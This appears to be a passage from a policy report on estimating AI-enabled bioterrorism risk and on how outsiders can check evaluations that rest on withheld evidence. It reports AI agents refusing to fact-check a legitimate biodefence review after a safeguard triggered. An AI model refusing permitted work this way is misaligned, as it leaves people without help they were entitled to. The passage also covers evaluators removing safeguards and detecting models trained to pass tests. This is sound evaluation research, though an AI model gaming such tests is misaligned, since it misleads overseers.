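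The published range of 10% to 40% is one of the narrowest in the model and is probably too narrow. Survey answers on whether a suitable design exists fell into two clusters, near yes and near no. If one exists, the product of the three judgements is 100% × 50% × 80%, or 40%. If none exists, the chance of an epidemic from a known design is close to zero. The average of 16% is a reasonable single estimate across these two possibilities, but the range should run from about zero to at least 40%.

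**Deaths.** Righetti bases the estimate of deaths per epidemic on natural pandemics, which have a large public literature. The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the few worst events, and releasing classified files would not give historians more of them to study. The main sources imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

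### What knowing one number would achieve

When several independent uncertain numbers are multiplied, the widest ranges dominate. If each parameter is roughly log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and has a width of *w*, the width *W* of the product is

log *W* = √[(log *w*₁)² + (log *w*₂)² + …]

For science graduates, the five parameters that determine the annual risk have widths of 4, 40, 7, 100 and 4, and their combined width is about 675. The table shows how much the combined width would shrink if researchers knew one or two of the parameters exactly.

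| What is known exactly | Width of graduates' annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 675-fold |
| Number of people | 580-fold |
| Operational success | 500-fold |
| Chance of an epidemic | 580-fold |
| Operational success and chance of an epidemic | 430-fold |
| Laboratory success | 215-fold |
| Attempt rate | 100-fold |

Laboratory success is the only badly uncertain parameter on which researchers can run experiments and publish the results. Knowing it exactly would cut the range by about two thirds but still leave a 215-fold range, wide enough to stretch from 0.01% a year to more than 2%.

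The whole estimate would improve less, because PhDs contribute most of the baseline risk and their laboratory success is only 10-fold uncertain to begin with. Knowing it would narrow their part of the estimate from about 360-fold to 220-fold. Righetti's published range for all three groups together is narrower than any of these, at 70-fold, probably because errors for separate groups partly cancel in the simulations. But someone who misjudges how rare the motive is would probably make the same mistake about all three groups, so the published range may be too narrow.

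No trial would measure laboratory success exactly, either. If half the participants in Righetti's imagined 100-person trial worked without the latest AI and had a true success rate of 1%, there would be a 61% chance that none of those 50 succeeded. A result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with any rate up to about 6%, which is higher than the top of the existing range. Such a trial could detect a jump to 11%, but it would leave the baseline as uncertain as before. Measuring a 1% rate to within a factor of two would take roughly 800 people, over five times as many as Active Site recruited. Applying the result to a real attacker would add uncertainty. If that step could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the 215-fold range would widen again to about 255-fold.

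On these figures, secrecy looks less important than the other obstacles. Publishing everything known about operational success and the chance of an epidemic would at most reduce the width from 675-fold to 430-fold, and would reduce it less if the secret evidence is inconclusive. But this conclusion depends on ranges that Righetti chose partly from evidence that readers can't see, so secrecy may also hide how uncertain these numbers are. If the range for the chance of an epidemic ran from 1% to 40%, for example, the combined width would be nearly 1,600-fold and this parameter would matter as much as laboratory success.

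A wide range also raises the average. Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated results, which run from 146 to 35,000. If those results are roughly log-normal, their average is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year, because the few highest results raise it so much. The average is the better figure for weighing the cost of safeguards. Evidence that narrowed the range would usually lower the average even if the median stayed the same, so defenders lose useful information when that evidence stays secret.

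Secrecy adds less uncertainty to a comparison of the risks with and without AI than to an estimate of either risk alone. In this scenario, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same with and without AI, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two risks. A government could therefore estimate how many times greater AI makes the risk without answering the most sensitive question in the model. It would still need the absolute level to decide how much to spend, and the terms no longer cancel if AI helps people find more dangerous viruses. Righetti's version of that scenario reaches about 50,000 deaths a year.

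### What forecasts and benchmarks add

Forecasters can estimate the total risk without estimating each parameter. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

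These figures look close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%, but the survey covers every human cause, including accidents and states, while Righetti covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors. The survey's figures should therefore be higher. However, the survey counts only events that kill at least 100,000 people, ten times Righetti's minimum, which should lower its figures. The two estimates would probably be further apart if they covered the same causes and used the same minimum.

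The two estimates aren't independent, either. Righetti used answers from the same survey to help set laboratory success, operational success and the attempt rate, and recruited the review panel's five forecasters from people who had given high-quality responses to it. Righetti reports not knowing the survey's overall risk estimate when the model produced 0.15%. That is somewhat reassuring, but errors in the shared inputs could still affect both estimates.

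The medians also hide a great deal of disagreement. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap, so at least one person in each such pair must have been overconfident. Events will take a very long time to show who was right. Ten years without an attack of this kind would barely favour an annual risk of 0.15% over one of 1%, because the chance of such a decade is 98.5% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher.

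Polls that ask only whether AI raises the risk are even less useful. Bettelheim and Owens report a poll in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That result is compatible with almost any value of any parameter in the model.

Benchmarks are even further from a risk estimate, although they supply most of the regular evidence about new models. No accepted formula converts a virology test score into a value for laboratory success. Righetti avoids the problem by defining the laboratory threshold as the result of a trial, so a developer with only benchmark scores must first guess what a trial would have found. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written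 tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. They want future studies to report separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Researchers using a model like Righetti's could then see which parts of laboratory success had improved and for whom.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), announced in September as a review of hundreds of papers, is mainly about the gap between these evaluations and real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked a group of Claude agents to check every statistic in the manuscript against its sources. This went well until the subject matter triggered an information-hazard safeguard and the agents began refusing. Nearly every other model Turner tried also refused, so Turner checked the paper by rereading it.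 The refusals are understandable, since the review discusses how people get around safeguards, but they made it harder to find errors in a paper about how to measure the risk.

### Partial evidence on attempts

AI developers now hold some evidence about the attempt rate that only governments could have collected before, because an attacker who asks a chatbot for help leaves a record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases it disclosed in September 2026. Five cases in nine months might suggest a rate of about seven a year, well above the 2.6 attempts a year that Righetti's model implies for the whole world.

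The comparison doesn't work, partly because Anthropic linked the cases to states, whereas Righetti's model excludes anyone who takes orders from a state. Anthropic also acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when capable people hide their motives. A case may be an early step towards a weapon, a defensive project, or ordinary science by someone who wasn't supposed to have access to the AI model.

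The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic said in a statement carried by the radio station WDBO that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Calculating a rate requires the total number of confirmed attempts and an estimate of how many the company missed. The rate must also cover people who used other companies' models, ran a downloaded model on their own computers, or never used AI.

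The five cases are a reason to take seriously the better-resourced groups that Righetti leaves out, but we can learn very little from them about how often a lone science graduate decides to start an epidemic.

Developers could still narrow the estimate of the attempt rate by publishing counts from their records. Suppose the true rate is ten times Righetti's central value, which is near the top of the range, and one company would notice a quarter of all attempts. It should see about five in nine months, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. A credible report of zero would therefore rule out the highest rates, provided the company could recognise an attempt. A bare count would also reveal little to attackers, whereas a detailed case study may show them how they were caught.

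## How outsiders can check results that stay secret

Righetti published a risk model with some of its evidence removed, so readers have to decide how far to trust the numbers that depend on that evidence. Readers of most model reports face the same decision, and in 2023 people who worked on AI and biological weapons argued heatedly about it.

### The 2023 dispute over secret evidence

A GovAI policy paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with downloadable weights, and gave biological weapons as one reason. The online essay *Propaganda or Science* checked the paper's citations on biological risk and concluded that they gave readers an "illusion of evidence".

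According to the essay, a chatbot adds to the danger only if it supplies information that people could not easily get elsewhere and a lack of information is a large part of what stops them. The best evidence the essay found came from Anthropic, which published its conclusions but not the observations behind them. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing the company's models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and that the effect was probably small but might become serious within two or three years. The essay's author wanted to know whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online, a question Anthropic could have answered without helping anyone build a weapon.

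The rest of the evidence traced back to a single experiment, which had no control group attempting the task with only a search engine. It therefore could not show that chatbots made any difference. The forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023) agreed that policy papers were making overconfident claims, and called for groups such as the British and American AI safety institutes to include better experiments in their tests.

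Biosecurity researchers replied that they often have evidence they consider dangerous to share. A detailed demonstration that a novice could succeed would be convincing partly because another novice could follow it. On this view, anyone who reads only the published papers will underestimate the risk, because the most worrying evidence is the most likely to stay private. One defender admitted that researchers can misread the examples they keep secret. Critics answered that a group seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence should make the rest of its reasoning as easy to check as possible, and should pay people who disagree with it to examine its case.

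The critics were right that the papers should have included a control group. Adding people who used only a search engine would not have made the results more dangerous to publish, so secrecy does not explain the omission. One of the researchers they criticised accepted that a control group would have made the work more rigorous, and that the results did not show that the models available at the time increased the risk. The larger studies since then, including the Active Site trial, have compared people with and without AI.

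The defenders were right that outsiders can infer little about whether a danger exists from a lack of public evidence. But a group with no secret evidence could make the same argument, and readers could not tell whether it had any. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find, as it did when researchers withheld the sequence of the supposedly new botulinum toxin.

Readers might try to correct for this by asking who benefits, but incentives are hard to interpret in practice. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has reason to understate the danger. Groups that exist to reduce a danger have reason to overstate it, and the essay complained that almost all the papers it thought were bad had been funded by one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Sometimes the same warning can be read either way. Anthropic's warning in 2023 could have led to regulation of Anthropic, which makes the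 warning more believable. But Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so a ban on releasing weights would mostly have hurt its competitors. Having somebody with less at stake examine the evidence is more useful.

### Attestation

McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestations for details that are too hazardous to print in a model report. In an attestation, an outside body states that it has seen the withheld material and says whether that material supports the developer's claim.

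The value of an attestation depends on how often the reviewer would refuse to give one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five claims based on withheld material is unsound, and that a careful reviewer endorses 95% of the sound claims and 10% of the unsound ones. The chance that an endorsed claim is unsound is then

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

If a more lenient reviewer endorses 70% of unsound claims, the chance that an endorsed claim is unsound is 16%, only slightly below readers' initial 20%. The two reviewers' statements would look the same in a model report. Readers could distinguish them only by knowing how often each reviewer had refused to endorse a claim, so reviewers should publish that number, which would be useless to an attacker.

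A developer could also ask several reviewers and publish only the favourable opinion. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of endorsing an unsound claim, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three endorses it is 27%. Naming the reviewer before testing begins would prevent this.

A reviewer can also judge only what the developer hands over. If an attestation covers the marking scheme for one test, readers still don't know whether the developer ran a second test and left it out.

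### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can run their own tests on the model instead of only reviewing documents. They may also know about foiled plots and past weapons programmes that are kept secret from companies, and they can store classified results securely. The public usually learns much less, sometimes only that the tests took place.

The tests are often rushed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a fully usable answer to a dangerous question once in 500 attempts, testers with time for 200 attempts have a 67% chance of never seeing one. With 2,000 attempts, that chance falls to 2%.

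Developers often give this access voluntarily, so an institute that embarrasses a company might have more trouble getting access to its next model. Governments also have their own interests, such as protecting a successful domestic industry. A statement from a technically expert agency is still very valuable, as when Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the cryptography findings of December 2026, but foreign readers may reasonably give such statements less weight.

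### Evaluators that publish their own reports

An independent evaluator can tell the public more than a developer or a government usually does, if it controls its own report. SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it tests a model. It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if somebody got around these safeguards. It reports which versions it received and which aspects of the model it had too little access to judge. It sometimes asks companies to pay for the work, but it discloses the funding and never lets payment depend on the results.

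SecureBio also guards against developers training a model to pass. It keeps some questions that it never shares and compares each model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the shared questions, it may have seen them. Developers receive only overall scores, which makes it harder to target particular questions.

Before publication, the developer can read the report and identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it can't have a result removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio also removes hazardous details. Readers therefore have to trust SecureBio's redactions instead of the developer's, but SecureBio promises to say whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers could easily make the same promise in their own reports.

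SecureBio works to reduce biological risks, and some of its researchers helped write one of the papers that critics attacked in 2023. If this biases its reports, it probably makes them more alarming, whereas a developer's bias usually makes its reports more reassuring. When the two agree, readers can be more confident than they could be in either alone. SecureBio also publishes reassuring results, as in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

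The weakest point in SecureBio's rules is that it issues its own report where it considers disclosure appropriate, which leaves room for the selective publication that distorts the record of uplift studies. A public list of every model it has tested, with or without results, would let readers see how many tests went unreported.

### Deeper access under confidentiality terms

Most outside evaluators can only type questions into a model and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

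| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as how likely the model is to choose each next word | A substantial amount | A large improvement in ability |
| AL3 | Examine everything inside the model and train it further | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

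The second level would make rare answers easier to detect. An evaluator who can see that the model gives a short answer a probability of 1 in 500 doesn't have to ask the question hundreds of times to find it. This works less well for long answers, which a model can word in many ways. At the third level, evaluators could train the model to stop refusing and then measure how well it answers.

An evaluator who knows how the developer tested a model, and what the results were, can look for what the developer missed instead of repeating the same work. More time and information would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

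But giving evaluators access can create hazards too. An evaluator with an unprotected model and details of its safeguards has much of what an attacker would want. An evaluator who works for several developers might reveal one company's trade secrets to another, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms where auditors read documents under supervision. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

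Confidentiality terms also limit what evaluators may tell the public. If an evaluator finds a serious problem but may describe it only to the developer, deeper access has improved the test but not public scrutiny. The agreement should therefore protect the evaluator's right to publish an overall conclusion, including an unfavourable one.

Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model. This would show more than the hashes that Anthropic publishes for software flaws, which show only that a hidden file has not changed. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. A proof would establish only that the score was genuine, so a biologist would still have to judge whether the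 test measured anything dangerous.

### Redactions and the laws that allow them

An outside body can also check what a developer has redacted from a report. METR did this when it read the redacted passages of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewer can judge whether those passages weaken the report's conclusion, and whether the developer had a good reason to redact them or only wanted to avoid embarrassment. This takes much less work than testing the model again. It would be especially useful in biology, although the reviewer would need enough expertise to recognise hazardous information and enough security to protect it.

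This kind of review cannot reveal a test that the developer never wrote about, because the test will be missing from both versions of the report that the reviewer compares. A reviewer also cannot confirm the numbers in a hidden passage just by reading it.

Several laws and codes now govern what developers may leave out:

| Rule | What developers may leave out of the public version | Must they describe what is missing? | Who sees the full version? |
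|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or that another law protects | Yes, as far as those concerns allow | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Trade secrets, private or legally protected information, and material that could endanger public safety | No | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |
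| EU code of practice | Sensitive commercial information, and material that would weaken safeguards | No | The EU's AI Office |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers can redact information hazards under the law's public safety exception, but they have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, so readers can at least see whether a developer is claiming a public danger or a trade secret. But the law doesn't require developers to routinely send the full text to anyone who could check that claim. The state's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but these are separate from the redacted documents. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,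 2025), a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. It would have let two state bodies request a version with only the redactions that federal law required, and made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten act is due to take effect in January 2027.

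The EU code does the most to ensure that somebody outside the company sees the evidence. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their full framework and model reports, unless national security law forbids it, and publish summaries if these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The public learns less about what is withheld than in California, because companies can leave material out of a summary without noting the omission.

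The two rules complement each other, because the public learns under California's rule that something is missing and a regulator can see what it is under the EU's. A developer could comply with both with little extra work.

The code also requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three levels, but the code doesn't define the phrases in practical terms.

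Even a regulator with the full text of a company's safety framework may struggle to hold the company to it. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

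### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Another option is managed access, in which any qualified researcher who asks can see the restricted evidence. The most developed example comes from a study of the software that DNA companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, found a weakness in this software involving AI protein-design tools. They told a few trusted people, including some in government, and worked secretly with DNA companies and biosecurity groups to fix it.

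Wittmann described the timetable on a Microsoft podcast. The main screening systems had a first fix within about two weeks. The team wrote a paper within a month and expanded it within two months, then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish. The team told the DNA industry's consortium about the problem around July 2024, released a preliminary paper that December, and published in *Science* in October 2025.

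Much of the delay came from contradictory advice. Some experts thought the possible consequences were so severe that nobody should ever share such information, and others thought nobody could build defences without it. Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, had asked early on whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's answer was that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including.

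James Diggans, a member of the team, told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers had an outsized influence on this review. He wanted researchers to agree on a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that they could argue about where to draw the line without misunderstanding each other.

The journal's reviewers instead asked for sensitive details that had been left out of the manuscript, even though the team had explained why it withheld them. The team then went back through the material and asked whether publishing each item would change the risk at all. According to Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, the version in *Science* contains much that was missing from the preliminary paper. This suggests that the team had been too cautious. The reviewers who corrected this had the job of checking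 the science, and most internal disclosure reviews have nobody in that role.

IBBIS now holds the material that is still restricted and sorts it into three tiers: the protein designs, the designs with their test results, and the software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and research purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

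Alexanian says the team designed the process around grounds for refusing applicants rather than grounds for admitting them, so most people with a reason to use the data should be able to get it. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why, and the committee gives its reasons to anyone it turns down, who can then dispute them. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

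The NSABB wanted a similar channel for the H5N1 papers, but no agency would run it. IBBIS was willing to run this one, and Microsoft could afford to pay for it, which few academic teams could do. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that independent researchers and small start-ups don't have the money for such systems, and that governments should help fund them. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. Without their input, a rule that favours people at well-known institutions could exclude many of the researchers who work closest to outbreaks.

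Unlike a single attestation, managed access lets several teams examine the same evidence without the original researchers choosing them, and lets those teams run new analyses as well as judge the old ones. But each new user adds a chance of a leak, and a leak is permanent. Non-disclosure terms might also prevent a researcher who finds a mistake from publishing the evidence for it. IBBIS could reduce this problem by promising in advance that users may always publish whether the original result held up.

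The process was also too slow for a field that changes quickly. Diggans would like a similar study every six months, and pointed out that the AI tools in this one were already two years old. If each study took 18 months to clear for publication, three more would be under way or finished before the first came out. Alexanian hopes other teams will move faster now that they have an example to follow, and IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with some of them.

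### Replication

In most sciences, the best check on a result is independent replication. To repeat a misuse test exactly, a second team would need the same model, questions, and elicitation and scoring methods. For an uplift study, it would also need similar participants. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not make exact replication possible, because the model version, the surrounding software or the test itself may be private.

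Replication is rare even when the research is not hazardous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and when the results were divided more finely, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about 52% of the time. Many of these differences probably come from different test settings rather than errors, but a reader with only one figure would not know how much the settings mattered.

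Information hazards explain only part of the shortage, because most AI benchmarks test harmless abilities and developers could safely publish the missing settings for those tests.

Partial checks, such as SecureBio's retest of o3 and Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site trial, have changed how people should read some misuse results. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) retested the updated screening software from Microsoft's study, but Horvitz had co-led that study, so the retest was not independent. As far as the public record shows, no separate team has repeated the Active Site trial or any of developers' weapons-planning trials.

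Outsiders would find it very hard to repeat a weapons-planning trial, but much easier to check the marking. A government institute could give the stored plans to a second group of experts, who would mark them without knowing which participants had used AI. The institute could then publish how closely the two sets of marks agreed, while keeping the plans and the marking scheme private. This would test one of the most subjective steps in the study, though it would not show whether the developer had chosen a good task.

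Repeating a harmless trial like Active Site's depends mostly on money and timing. By the time a second team had recruited its participants, developers would have replaced the original models. If the team used new models and found more uplift, nobody could tell whether the models had improved or the first result had been a fluke. The team could separate these explanations by giving one group the old models and another the new ones, but only if developers kept the old versions available. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access so that outsiders can replicate tests after a newer model has come out.
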